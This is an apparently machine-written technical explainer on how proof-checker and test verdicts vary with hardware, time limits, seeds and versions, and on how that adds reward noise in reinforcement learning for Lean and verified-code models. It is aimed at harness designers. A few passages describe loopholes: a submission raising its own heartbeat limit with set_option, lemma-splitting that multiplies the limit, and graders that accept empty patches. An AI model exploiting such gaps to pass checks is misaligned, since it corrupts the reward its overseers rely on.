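# Verifier verdicts that change with the machine, the time limit or the random seed, as reward noise in reinforcement learning

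## How a verdict on a proof or program comes to depend on the machine

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards trains language models using a computer program that decides whether an answer earns a reward. When the answers are mathematical proofs or software, this program is a checker, which can be a proof assistant, a program verifier or a test suite. The checker's result for one output is its *verdict*, which can be accepted, rejected, or stopped at a limit. The training loop usually gives a reward of 1 for accepted and 0 for anything else. Some verdicts on the same output change with the computer, the software versions or the time limit, and these changes add noise to the reward.

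Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Suppose a correct Lean proof takes 40 seconds of processor time to check, and the training loop allows 60 seconds of clock time. On an idle server, Lean accepts the proof after 40 seconds and the model receives a reward of 1. An hour later the model writes the same proof, but the server is now running twice as many checks as it has processor cores. Each check gets about half a core, so Lean completes only about 30 of the 40 seconds of work within the limit. The training loop stops the check, records a failure and gives a reward of 0.

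The figures are invented, but the scoring rule is real. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trained Lean provers by reinforcement learning, and its reward function gives a proof that times out the same failure reward as a proof with a syntax error.

How much load matters depends on what the clock covers. Ren and Li (2026), in *Isabelle Pool Server*, measured Isabelle, another proof assistant, on a host with 32 cores. Going from one worker to 32 raised the median time of a checking call only from 0.41 to 0.52 seconds, and no call timed out. Starting a session, which loads the mathematical library, took 6 seconds on the idle host and 156 seconds when 32 workers were running. A time limit that includes this startup would therefore cut off proofs that would pass if the clock started afterwards. *Running Lean at Scale*, the company Harmonic's account of its training infrastructure, describes a router that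 holds each request in a queue until a processor is free. This keeps checks from competing for cores, but a request can still time out in the queue if the clock runs while it waits.

### What the three kinds of checker do

A Lean proof starts from a *goal*, the statement to prove, and consists of *tactics*, commands that replace a goal with simpler ones until none is left. Harmonic's example is the theorem that x·x = 4 if x is 2 or −2. One tactic splits the goal into the two cases, and others substitute the value of x and do the arithmetic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes two stages in Lean's work. *Elaboration* runs the tactics, matches them with theorems from the library and builds a complete formal proof. The *kernel* then checks that proof. Elaboration can be slow because a single tactic may search through many possibilities.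 Lean therefore counts its work in units called *heartbeats* and can stop elaboration after a set number of them without reading a clock.

A program verifier proves that a program meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that looks for a number x in an array. The method's specification requires that the returned position lie between 0 and the array's length, that the array hold x at that position if it is inside the array, and that no earlier position hold x. The programmer adds annotations, such as facts that stay true on every pass through the loop. The verifier turns the program, specification and annotations into *proof obligations*, logical formulas that must hold for every input, and passes them to an *SMT solver* such as Z3 or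 cvc5. An SMT solver searches for a solution to a formula with arithmetic, arrays and similar theories, or for a proof that none exists. To check an obligation, it searches for a case that violates it, and if it proves that there is none, the obligation holds. *Synthesizing Proofs Using Proof Sharding and Exploration* (2026) notes that Dafny, F\* and Verus, three languages for verified programs, all rely on Z3. The solver's search follows rules of thumb, and renaming a variable or changing the random seed can alter the path it takes. *Solver instability* is a change in the solver's outcome or run time after a change that leaves the formula's meaning intact.

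A test suite runs the program only on the inputs that somebody wrote down. One test might pass the array 3, 5, 5 and the number 5 to the search method and expect position 1. The verifier's acceptance, by contrast, covers every array.

In each case the simplest reward is the verdict itself. Kim and Yun define a score that is 1 if the proof passes Lean and 0 otherwise. Ma and colleagues use a finer reward, the weighted fraction of proof obligations that the verifier can establish. If the solver ran out of time on one obligation, the model would lose part of its reward under this scheme but all of it under a binary reward.

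### Three ways for a verdict to change

A *nondeterministic verdict* can differ between two runs on the same output with the same settings. For example, a *flaky test* both passes and fails on unchanged code. It may start two threads and pass only if thread A's message arrives before thread B's, as it does on most runs. The infrastructure that runs a checker can also change the verdict. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), the record of a large Lean project, covers 4,113 runs of automatic audit jobs. Of the 49 that failed, 42 did so because of a transient timeout, an error in fetching the code or an empty job step. The other seven failures were related to the Lean files. The proof on the loaded server is another example of a nondeterministic verdict, since its settings stayed the same and only the other jobs on the machine changed.

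Other verdicts are the same on every run but still depend on a *resource limit*, the amount of time, memory or counted work after which the harness stops the checker. A *resource-dependent verdict* is one that would differ under another resource limit or on other hardware. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) stops Lean after 400,000 heartbeats. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) allows 800,000 when labelling proofs. A correct proof that needs 500,000 heartbeats would fail on every run under the first limit and pass on every run under the second. Both harnesses also have a clock limit, of 120 and 180 seconds, so a slow machine can still change the verdict.

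Verdicts also change with the software version. Milikic and colleagues checked 23,092 proof attempts by one public model under two versions of Lean, 4.9 and 4.15. The verdicts agreed on 98.9% of them. Of the 259 that changed, 247 went from valid to invalid under the newer version. Asking which version was wrong about those 247 makes little sense, because a proof script refers to theorems and tactics by name, and the same text can be a valid proof with one set of libraries and produce an error with the next.

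Most verdicts depend much less on the machine than these examples suggest. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean, reports a trial in which three checking systems processed the same 5,000 proofs with a limit of 150 seconds. All three returned the same verdict on every proof: 4,708 passed, 287 failed and five timed out. One system checked 2.13 proofs per second and another only 1.03, but this presumably made no difference because so few proofs came near the limit. Verdicts are more likely to change on slow proofs, and reinforcement learning on hard problems may well produce more of those than a ready-made collection contains.

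### Why "stopped at the limit" is not a refutation

Lean rejects a proof with an error message when it reaches a step that fails, but if the harness stops it after 10 seconds, it has reached no conclusion, and the same proof may pass with a limit of 60 seconds. A timeout can be even less informative with an SMT-based verifier, because it often gives the programmer no hint about which proof obligation is the hard one.

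Training loops set limits anyway, because one tactic that runs forever would take a worker out of service. Ren and Li list provers whose limits run from 2 seconds per call to 300. Some of these calls check a single step and others a whole proof, so the figures do not compare directly, but a limit can clearly be too tight. Kim and Yun trained with limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof, and the 5-second limit gave the worst results, since even fairly simple proofs often needed longer. (The 30-second limit was not the best either. They found the best balance at 15.)

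The best evidence on what a timeout means comes from Milikic and colleagues, who checked 24,576 proof attempts from their training setup with 64 parallel workers and a limit of 60 seconds. They reran the 870 attempts that timed out with a limit of 600 seconds. Lean reached a verdict on 797 of them, and 463 of those, or 58.1%, were valid proofs. Among the attempts that had finished within 60 seconds, 63.9% were valid. In this experiment, then, whether an attempt timed out had almost no bearing on whether the proof was correct. A training loop that scores these timeouts as 0 penalizes a group of proofs that are more often valid than not. The experiment covers only one model and one set of problems, and the share of valid proofs could be quite different elsewhere.

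Lean Kernel Arena, a public benchmark that compares independent proof checkers for Lean, counts a checker that exceeds the time limit as having declined the test and leaves that test out of its correctness score.

### The reference verdict and the acceptance probability

Verdicts are judged against a *reference verdict*, which is the verdict in a stated, pinned environment with a generous limit. *Pinning* means fixing versions, seeds, limits and hardware so that anyone can repeat the verdict. A *false rejection* rejects what the reference accepts, and a *false acceptance* accepts what the reference rejects. The reference is a convention and may not settle every case. After 600 seconds, 73 of the 870 proofs were still undecided.

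In the published counts, about 15,000 valid proofs finished within 60 seconds and 463 did not. Judged against the 600-second run, the 60-second limit falsely rejected about 3% of the proofs known to be correct.

That 3% is an average over all proofs, most of which have no risk and a few of which have a large one. The *acceptance probability* q of an output is the chance that the checker accepts it on one run. An easy correct proof has q = 1 and a plainly wrong one has q = 0. If the server in the opening example is overloaded during 30% of its checks, the 40-second proof has q = 0.7. With a reward of 1 or 0, q is also the average reward that the output would earn over many runs.

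Repeated runs give an estimate of q, but they do not show whether the verdict is right. The proof that needs 500,000 heartbeats has q = 0 under a limit of 400,000, so every run would reject it. A wrong verdict that recurs on every run is a *persistent error*, and only a comparison with the reference reveals it.

Theoretical work often describes verifier errors more coarsely. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a verifier by two numbers, the rate ρ₀ at which it accepts incorrect answers and the rate ρ₁ at which it rejects correct ones. They assume that ρ₀ is the same for all incorrect answers and ρ₁ is the same for all correct ones, but acknowledge that real verifiers can violate this assumption. Time limits violate it badly, because a correct proof that takes 59 seconds to check is more likely to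 time out than one that takes one second.

### Errors in one direction and errors in both

Lean accepts a proof only when it holds a complete formal proof that the kernel has checked. Heavy load or a short time limit can keep Lean from getting that far, so it may reject a valid proof, but neither can make it accept a proof with a missing step. The same holds for a program verifier, which accepts only after the solver has proved every obligation. This assumes that the checker is *sound*, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. Lean's official checker rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena's current suite.

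Some exceptions come from the environment. Lean's `native_decide` command accepts the result of compiled code without a check by the kernel. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026), a report on a very large computer proof, describes an experiment in which Lean accepted a proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof, because a toy program's compiled library came from an earlier version of its definition. Ren and Li recall that the developers of the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 found some of its benchmark scores were too high, because a bug kept Lean from reporting proofs that contained `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. Such accidents seem rare in ordinary training data. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, a text scan of 7,217 accepted proofs found no use of `native_decide`.

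Tests can err in both directions. A correct program fails if another process is using the network port that the test needs. A faulty program that loses data when two threads collide passes if they don't collide during the test, and the model is then rewarded for faulty code. Speed measurements can also err in both directions. If the task is to make a program 10% faster and the measurement varies by a few percentage points, an 8% gain will sometimes pass and a 12% gain will sometimes fail. One remedy is to require a *margin*, a minimum distance between the measured value and the threshold, before trusting the verdict.

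For a Lean proof, then, a single accepted run nearly settles the matter. For a program with a timing bug, it settles very little.

### From verdicts to updates: policy gradients and GRPO

In this kind of training the model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. A *policy-gradient* method samples some answers, obtains their rewards, and adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. Each answer's *advantage* is a number that sets how strongly the adjustment raises that answer's probability, or lowers it if the number is negative.

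*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) computes the advantage by comparing answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, the checker scores each of them, and answer i with reward rᵢ receives

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Every token of the answer gets the same advantage. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model and usually adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

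Milikic and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, so this example uses eight proofs of one theorem. Three are correct, five are wrong, and the verifier judges all eight correctly, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and their standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct proof receives an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one receives (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero. On a theorem that the model rarely proves, a correct proof receives a larger advantage, about +2.65 if it is the only one of the eight. If all eight proofs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the group.

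The formula includes the rewards but not how the checker produced them. If a busy server slows the check of one of the three correct proofs until it times out, that proof gets the same negative advantage as the wrong ones, and the update makes it less probable.

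## Pinning the environment and measuring how often verdicts still change

Measuring how often a busy server causes correct proofs to fail verification requires recording the conditions behind each verdict and verifying the same output a second time. A reward log that contains only ones and zeros doesn't have enough information to identify these failures.

### What to pin and what to record

The verifier's version is one of several things to pin. Ma and colleagues call it "part of the experimental specification", because the verifier defines the reward. They report using Dafny 4.11.0 for some experiments and Nagini 1.2.0, a verifier for Python programs, for others.

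| Item | How it can change a verdict |
|---|---|
| Checker version | A tactic or an annotation can behave differently in the next release |
| Library versions, down to the exact commit | Proofs refer to theorems by name, and names change |
| Solver version and options | Another release may search in another order |
| Container image, identified by a hash of its contents | A label such as "latest" can point to a different image next week |
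| Random seeds of the solver and the tests | A different seed can lead to a different search or test order |
| Limits on time, memory and counted work, and the moment the clock starts | A limit that includes startup leaves less time for the proof |
| Processor type and memory size | A slower processor completes less work in 60 seconds |
| Number of parallel jobs and cores per job | Jobs that compete for cores run more slowly |
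| Cache state | A check that has to load the library first takes longer |

A team can fix most of these in a configuration file. The load on a shared machine is harder to control, so the harness should at least record it with each verdict. Milikic and colleagues' comparison of two Lean pipelines includes a good example of a short record. They ran Lean 4.15.0 with 64 workers on a machine with 72 AMD EPYC 7R13 processors, limited each proof to 60 seconds, and retried once after a timeout. A reader can tell from this that the workers did not outnumber the processors.

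A log meant for measuring stability needs an entry for every attempt, because retries hide changes in the verdict. If a proof times out and then passes, its final verdict is the same as that of a proof that passed the first time. The cloud service in *AXLE* automatically retries a request after a worker crash or a network error, without reporting the retry to the client.

Cache state can affect more than speed. A Lean server can keep the mathematical library in memory between requests, but if it shares one process among many requests, it may also carry over definitions or options from an earlier proof. *AXLE* avoids this by running each request in its own process. *LeanFlow* (2026), a system for translating mathematics into Lean, uses a cached environment to give the model quick feedback but uses the standard Lean tools to decide whether to accept the final file. A training loop could reasonably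 do the same if the final check is fast enough.

A list of versions may omit a dependency without anyone noticing, because the developer's machine already has it. *Lean-PEP* (2026), a project that produces Lean proofs of bounds on algorithms, tested its list by installing Lean 4.31.0 and nine pinned dependencies in an empty directory, with inherited search paths cleared so that Lean could not pick up files from the old installation. Lean accepted the archived proof again. This is good evidence that the list was complete, but a test of one proof on one laptop doesn't measure how stable verdicts are elsewhere. Checking times for seven of the project's inputs ranged from 46 to 68 seconds on that laptop, so a 60-second limit would have let some checks finish and stopped others.

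Some failures happen before the checker examines the output. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes a training system for coding agents, lists graders that needed network access and repositories that had not built completely. In both cases the reward no longer depended on what the agent had written. The remedies were to package everything the grader needs in advance and to report a failed setup as such instead of giving a reward of zero. The verdict log therefore needs a separate status for cases where the checker never ran properly.

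Pinning a version also stops working once that version can no longer be installed. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *REAP* from the work of programmers at Meta, where package managers delete old compilers and command-line tools after 30 to 365 days and code-search services index only recent versions of the code. They therefore rebuild the benchmark at intervals instead of freezing it. A team with a smaller environment can take the easier option of keeping its own copy of the container image.

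### Checking the same outputs twice

Once the environment is pinned, the next step is to rerun the checker on a sample of stored outputs with the same settings and count how many verdicts change. The outputs should come from the policy in training, because ready-made proofs can be far too easy. In the *AXLE* trial, where no verdict differed, the median proof took less than a second to elaborate, against a limit of 150 seconds.

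Suppose an output has acceptance probability q, and the two runs are independent. The chance that the checker accepts it first and rejects it second is q(1 − q). The chance of the opposite order is (1 − q)q. The two verdicts therefore differ with probability

2q(1 − q).

If a checker passes an output with probability q, two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single verdict, scored as 1 or 0, is q(1 − q), which is half of that. So half the share of verdicts that change between two runs estimates the average variance that the checker adds to the reward, even if q is unknown for each output.

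For example, suppose a team verifies 2,000 outputs twice and the verdict changes for 60 of them. The disagreement rate is 60/2,000 = 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.3% to 3.8%. The average verdict variance is half the disagreement rate, or 0.015.

Very different situations can produce the 3% average. Perhaps 6% of the outputs have q = 0.5, or one output in six has q = 0.9, and the rest never change. Or every output might have q ≈ 0.985, as it would if a random fault stopped 1.5% of all checks. Running the 60 changed outputs ten more times each would distinguish these cases, since the checker would accept them about half the time in the first case, about 90% of the time in the second and almost always in the third. This takes little compute and helps identify what to repair, because a random fault would suggest a problem in the infrastructure, while a small group of unstable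 outputs would suggest that something about those outputs makes their verdicts change.

The disagreement rate also differs from the error rate. If a correct proof has q = 0.98, a single run wrongly rejects it 2% of the time, but two runs disagree 3.9% of the time. If it has q = 0, every run wrongly rejects it, so no two runs disagree.

The formula assumes independent runs. For the 40-second proof on the overloaded server, with q = 0.7, two independent runs disagree 42% of the time. But if the team runs the proof twice within the same minute, both runs are under the same load and almost always agree. The second run should therefore happen hours later, on whichever machine the scheduler picks, under the normal training load. It must also bypass any cache of old verdicts, which would just return the first verdict again.

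Both runs should also start from the same cache state. Jha and colleagues run each candidate test three times on the original code and use only the third result, because the first runs often fail while the build system is still setting up the sandbox. If a training loop takes its rewards from cold first runs, comparing a cold run with a warm one combines two acceptance probabilities, q₁ and q₂. The disagreement rate is then q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁), and half of that rate no longer equals the variance of either run's verdict.

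Even when no verdict changes in a sample, the true disagreement rate may be above zero. If the true rate is d, the chance of seeing no change in 1,000 pairs is (1 − d)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at d ≈ 0.003, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.3%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of pairs. For the 5,000 proofs in the *AXLE* trial, that is 0.06% for any two of the systems, though only for proofs as easy as those.

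Whether a disagreement rate of 0.3% is small depends on the number of verdicts. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training run that made an estimated 199,662 verifier calls on Dafny programs. Checking all of those programs again would change about 600 verdicts at a rate of 0.3% and about 6,000 at 3%.

### Splitting the sample by closeness to the limit

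A plain random sample consists mostly of outputs whose verdicts were never likely to change. Suppose a team has stored 100,000 outputs, and 2% of them used more than half of the 60-second limit or timed out. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about 40 of these slow outputs. If 30% of their verdicts change on a second run and no others do, the team sees about 12 changes, which is too few for a good estimate of how often verdicts on slow outputs change.

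Sampling the two groups separately is better, with, say, 500 outputs near the limit and 1,500 far from it. With the same underlying rates, the team would see about 150 changes in the near group, which would put that group's disagreement rate between 26% and 34%. Seeing no changes in the far group would put its rate below 0.2%. The rate for all outputs is the average of the two groups' rates, weighted by each group's true share of outputs: 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0% = 0.6%. The far group could add at most another 0.2 percentage points.

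Rerunning the fast outputs takes little processor time, even though there are more of them. At one second each, 1,500 reruns take 25 minutes, while 500 reruns near the time limit can take more than eight hours.

Separate disagreement rates for outputs near the time limit and for the rest stay useful when the policy changes. If the model starts to write longer proofs and the share near the limit grows from 2% to 10%, the overall disagreement rate rises from 0.6% to 3%, even though the checker and the machines are the same. A team that knows only the old average would probably look for a fault in its servers. Repeating the measurement periodically during training guards against this mistake, as does logging the share of outputs near the limit, which takes no extra effort.

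If the harness stops a check after a fixed amount of counted work rather than a fixed time, closeness to the limit should be measured as the share of that amount used. For test suites, running time may be the wrong variable, since a test with two competing threads can finish in a millisecond and still give different verdicts between runs. Tests could instead be split by whether they use threads, clocks or the network.

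### Errors that two identical runs cannot reveal

A persistent error, such as rejecting the 500,000-heartbeat proof under a limit of 400,000, does not add to the disagreement rate. To find such an error, the team needs a third run under different conditions, usually with a much larger limit.

Comparing the three verdicts separates the possible causes. If an output fails twice at 60 seconds and passes at 600, the 60-second limit is probably too short. If it fails once and passes once at 60 seconds, the load or a random seed is the more likely cause. Without a repeat at 60 seconds, a long run like the 600-second rerun by Milikic and colleagues can't show how many of the newly passing proofs had first failed by chance.

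Raising the time limit fixes only the errors that the limit causes. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, studied coding agents on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. They ran each project's tests in a pinned Docker container but wrote their own scoring program, because they needed a score after every round and the official program gives one only at the end. Before using their program, they tested it on 50 patches that the benchmark lists as correct, and it rejected 23. The rejections had five causes, all in the new program, and each rejection would have counted as the model's mistake. Pinning the container did not prevent these errors, and nothing suggests that rerunning the same patches would have exposed them.

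They fixed the two causes that affected several tasks and rebuilt the task pool, which then had 55 tasks. They warn that the new pool favors projects their scorer can handle and is plausibly easier than the full benchmark. Removing tasks with bad verdicts is often practical, but it changes which tasks the model learns from.

Outputs known to be correct are an easy control for any checker. Ma and colleagues ran the reference programs of three evaluation suites through their own tools and dropped any that did not verify. In the Dafny suite, 1 of 132 programs failed, as did 14 of 106 in the Nagini suite. A model that reproduced one of those 14 programs exactly would have received a failing verdict.

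Grading an output that must fail, such as an empty patch, checks for the opposite error, in which the verifier passes work it should reject. In *LEGO-RL*, the grader applied the reference patch in 2.5% of cases, so the reward in those cases did not depend on the agent's work. Jha and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a test fails once because of an infrastructure fault and enters the benchmark as evidence of a bug. The same test later passes with an empty patch and inflates the scores. Running the grader once on an empty patch exposes both problems.

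Neither pinning the environment nor measuring how often verdicts change will reveal that a test suite is too weak. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Those solutions pass on every machine and under every limit, including in a generous reference environment, so rejecting them requires better tests.

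### Why pinning does not remove an error

If the team with the overloaded server moves the checker to dedicated machines and fixes the number of parallel jobs, the load no longer varies, so the proof's q changes from 0.7 to either 1 or 0. Every run accepts the proof if the machines are fast enough, and rejects it if they have slower processors or the team has also tightened the time limit.

The disagreement rate falls from 42% to zero in both cases. In the second case, however, the model's average reward for a correct proof also falls from 0.7 to 0, so the reward is worse than before pinning despite the perfect rerun result. A low disagreement rate should therefore never be used as evidence that a checker is reliable without the result of the third run.

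Repeatable errors also affect a model differently from random ones. A verifier that always rejects a particular correct answer pushes the model the same way every time, whereas random errors reject that answer only some of the time. Experiments on noisy rewards mostly cover random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) draws new noise each time a prompt comes up, and notes that its controlled experiments "do not model persistent verifier blind spots". Any tolerance for noise found in such experiments may not carry over to a verifier whose errors are repeatable because a team has pinned its environment.

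Pinning is still worthwhile because a repeatable error is much easier to find and fix. A developer can rerun the rejected patch, read the same error message and test a fix. If an error appears on only one run in thirty, the developer needs many runs to tell whether a fix worked. Pinning also lets a team change one setting at a time and attribute any new verdicts to that setting.

### Separating the checker's variation from the model's

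Scores on coding benchmarks also vary from run to run because the model writes something different each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks graded by tests. They combined three models, two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, or 60,000 attempts in total.

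Across ten identical runs, the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst run, depending on the combination of model and agent program. With one agent program, Qwen3-32B solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of tasks. With the same program at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable next token, it still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this variation to causes including rounding in parallel arithmetic and the way inference software groups requests.

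It would be a mistake to read these ranges as a measure of unstable tests. Every run produced new patches, so a task could change from solved to unsolved because the patch was different or because the tests behaved differently. The two parts can be written down separately. Let Q be the acceptance probability of the patch that the model happens to write for a task. The variance of the final verdict on that task is

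average of Q(1 − Q) + variance of Q.

The first term comes from the checker and the second from the model's sampling. Grading each stored patch twice and applying the same halving as before gives an estimate of the first term, without the model generating any new text.

Bjarnason and colleagues did not grade fixed patches repeatedly, but we can use their numbers to estimate roughly how much of the variance in benchmark scores could come from the tests. Suppose two gradings of the same patch disagree 3% of the time, which makes the average grading variance 0.015 per task. Over 500 tasks, this would give the benchmark score a standard deviation of √(0.015/500) ≈ 0.55 percentage points. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points, so grading would account for about 13% of the variance. To account for all of it, two gradings of the same patch would have to disagree about 22% of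 the time, which seems implausible for a curated benchmark. The estimate assumes that faults on different tasks are independent, and an outage that hits many tasks at once could change the score much more.

There is also direct evidence that much of the spread comes from differences in the model's text. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one run began to search for a particular class and the other began to look more widely through the source code. The first eventually inserted its code in the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded, so the opposite verdicts can be explained without any change in the tests.

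Running a test repeatedly on the same patch shows whether the test is flaky, because any change of verdict must come from running the test. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) does this for a small set of suspicious tests, those that passed on the reference patch and failed on a model's patch. It runs each of them 20 times on the reference patch and filters out the flaky ones. A test that passes all 20 runs could still be flaky, because at 95% confidence 20 passes rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

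A team can compare two checker configurations with much less work by running both on the same stored patches. This removes the model's sampling from the comparison and shows which verdicts changed. Full benchmark runs include that sampling, and Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median variation they observed, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points between two agents takes about 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

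### Repeating a training run

One changed verdict puts an evaluation off by one task, but in training it can change the advantage of every sample in the group. If one of the three correct proofs in the earlier group of eight times out, the advantage of the other two rises from about +1.29 to +1.73, and the remaining six, including the one that timed out, get about −0.58. The update then produces slightly different parameters, which can change the model's next samples and, through them, later updates.

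A rerun is likely to diverge from the original very early. The smallest batch that Ma and colleagues use for their largest model has 128 attempts, 8 for each of 16 problems. Suppose each attempt gets a single verdict. If two checks of the same output disagree 3% of the time, the chance that all 128 verdicts match is 0.97¹²⁸, or about 2%, so the rerun would almost certainly receive at least one different reward in its first step. If they disagree 0.3% of the time, the chance that all the verdicts match is about 68% per step, and the first difference would come after about three steps on average.

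A rerun therefore needs the old verdicts to reproduce the rewards. The log should hold the full text of each output, its verdict, the reason for any stop, the time and counted work used, the machine, the attempt number and an identifier for the pinned environment. A developer can then feed the stored outputs and verdicts back into the training code and recompute the updates without calling the checker.

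Stored verdicts alone do not guarantee an identical rerun, because the log has no verdict for any new proof the model writes. Ma and colleagues fix the random seeds and the order of the problems, but note that an exact repeat also depends on how the distributed system schedules its work. Most teams probably don't need an exact repeat. They need the log to find out why a particular update happened, and several runs with different seeds to judge whether a method works.

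A verdict cache uses the same information during training. When the model writes an output that the checker has already judged, the harness looks up the earlier verdict and skips the check. Ma and colleagues do this within each training step and treat timeouts as failures. A cache saves time and ensures that two identical proofs in one group receive the same reward. Without it, one copy could pass and the other time out, and the update would try to both raise and lower the probability of the same text.

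The drawback of caching is that it preserves a wrong first verdict. Suppose the model writes the same proof ten times, and each fresh check accepts it with probability q = 0.7. If every copy is checked, about seven will be rewarded, and ten rejections in a row are practically impossible. With a permanent cache, there is a 30% chance that the first check fails and all ten copies receive zero. The average reward over many such proofs is the same, but the cache makes a random error on any one proof persistent. Limiting the cache to one training step, as Ma and colleagues do, also limits how long a wrong verdict can last. A harness could also store only finished verdicts and recheck proofs that timed out, though this is a retry rule, which has its own side effects.

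An upgrade in the middle of training changes many verdicts at once. Milikic and colleagues found that nearly all the verdicts that changed between Lean 4.9 and 4.15 went from valid to invalid. Those changes would immediately lower the average reward by about one percentage point, even with the same model, and someone watching the training curve could easily mistake the drop for a decline in ability. The model would then start to unlearn the theorem names and tactics that no longer work. The team may want this, but the rewards from before and after the upgrade would no longer measure the same thing.

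If an upgrade can't wait for the next training run, it should happen between two steps, so that no group contains verdicts from both versions. Checking a stored sample under both versions will show how much the average reward changes for reasons unrelated to the model. The cache's lookup key must include the environment's identifier. Otherwise a proof that only the old version accepts will keep earning a reward after the upgrade, and the model will keep learning to write it.

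## Setting heartbeat and time limits for Lean proofs

A team that has pinned the versions of Lean and its libraries must still decide when to stop checking a slow proof. Lean can stop its own work after a set number of heartbeats, and the harness can stop the whole process after a set number of seconds. The heartbeat limit is better for deciding rewards because it depends much less on the machine. However, it doesn't cover every part of the check, so a harness needs both limits.

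### The stages of a check

Suppose a model submits a proof that a + 0 = a for every natural number a, and the proof is the single tactic `simp`, which simplifies the goal with known equations. Lean first loads the libraries that the file imports. It then works through the file one command at a time, where a command is a unit such as a definition or a theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the first three of the following stages and the small kernel that they lead to:

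1. The parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. A missing bracket causes an error here.
2. Macro expansion replaces convenient shorthand with more basic syntax.
3. Elaboration translates the result into Lean's core language, which is much simpler than the one people write. Lean works out that "+" means addition of natural numbers, runs `simp` and builds the complete proof.
4. The kernel checks that proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes the kernel as a program with only the machinery that Lean's logic requires.

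The heartbeat limit covers the elaboration stage. In the Lean Zulip thread *Execute monad with timeout* (Aniva, 2024), the Lean developer Sebastian Ullrich said that a heartbeat limit can stop a long computation if the running code calls the function `checkSystem` often enough. Lean's basic functions do this, but a custom tactic with its own long loop might not, and it could then run far past the limit.

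The heartbeat limit does not bound the time Lean spends loading libraries or parsing, and it is safer not to rely on it to bound the kernel's time either, which can be a substantial share of the total. In *Is count_heartbeats broken*, a discussion started by Kudryashov (2025), Michael Stoll posted a slow lemma about number fields. One tactic in its proof took 3.5 seconds, and type checking, which the kernel does, took 4.3 seconds.

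### What a heartbeat counts

The Lean Language Reference's *Timing* defines the heartbeat count as the number of "small" memory allocations on the current thread. Lean allocates memory whenever it creates an object, such as part of a formula, so the count roughly follows how much Lean builds while searching for a proof. The same page mentions a function that adds to the count artificially, for code that does a lot of work with few allocations.

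Users set Lean's heartbeat options in thousands. According to Lean's developer documentation, the internal count is 1,000 times the number in `set_option maxHeartbeats`, so the default limit of 200,000 allows 200 million small allocations. A harness that sets the limit through Lean's internal interface has to multiply by 1,000 itself. If it passes 200,000 unchanged, Lean stops after a thousandth of the intended work.

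A second limit covers *instance synthesis*, the search Lean uses to establish, for example, that the real numbers have an addition operation or form a field. The Lean Language Reference's *Instance Synthesis* gives a default limit of 20,000 heartbeats per search. A proof can therefore fail on one difficult search after using only a tenth of its main heartbeat limit.

Setting either option to 0 removes that limit and leaves the other in place. Buzzard (2024), in *debugging typeclass failure involving timeout*, set both to 0 because an instance search kept timing out. Lean found the instance after 608 seconds on a fast machine. The instance existed despite the earlier timeouts, but few training loops could wait ten minutes for one search.

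The count also starts again with each command. Dorais (2021), in *Heartbeats*, asked whether splitting a long proof into lemmas would help it stay under the limit, and Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, confirmed that it would. If a reward relies on this limit, a submission with ten lemmas gets ten allowances, and under the default limit it could use almost 2 million heartbeats without an error.

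A submission can change the heartbeat limit. Kocsis (2024), in *A question about Lean*, hit the default limit in a proof with many cases, and another user suggested putting `set_option maxHeartbeats 400000 in` before the theorem. A model can write the same line, perhaps after learning it from proofs on the internet, and so set its own limit if the harness accepts it.

Heartbeats are a poor measure of memory use, so a harness needs a separate memory limit. In the discussion that Dorais started, another user proposed a rule of 10 kilobytes per heartbeat, and de Moura replied that it fails for some programs. A loop that keeps allocating and freeing small objects uses many heartbeats and little memory, while allocating a few very large arrays uses few heartbeats and a lot of memory.

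### How deterministic a "deterministic timeout" is

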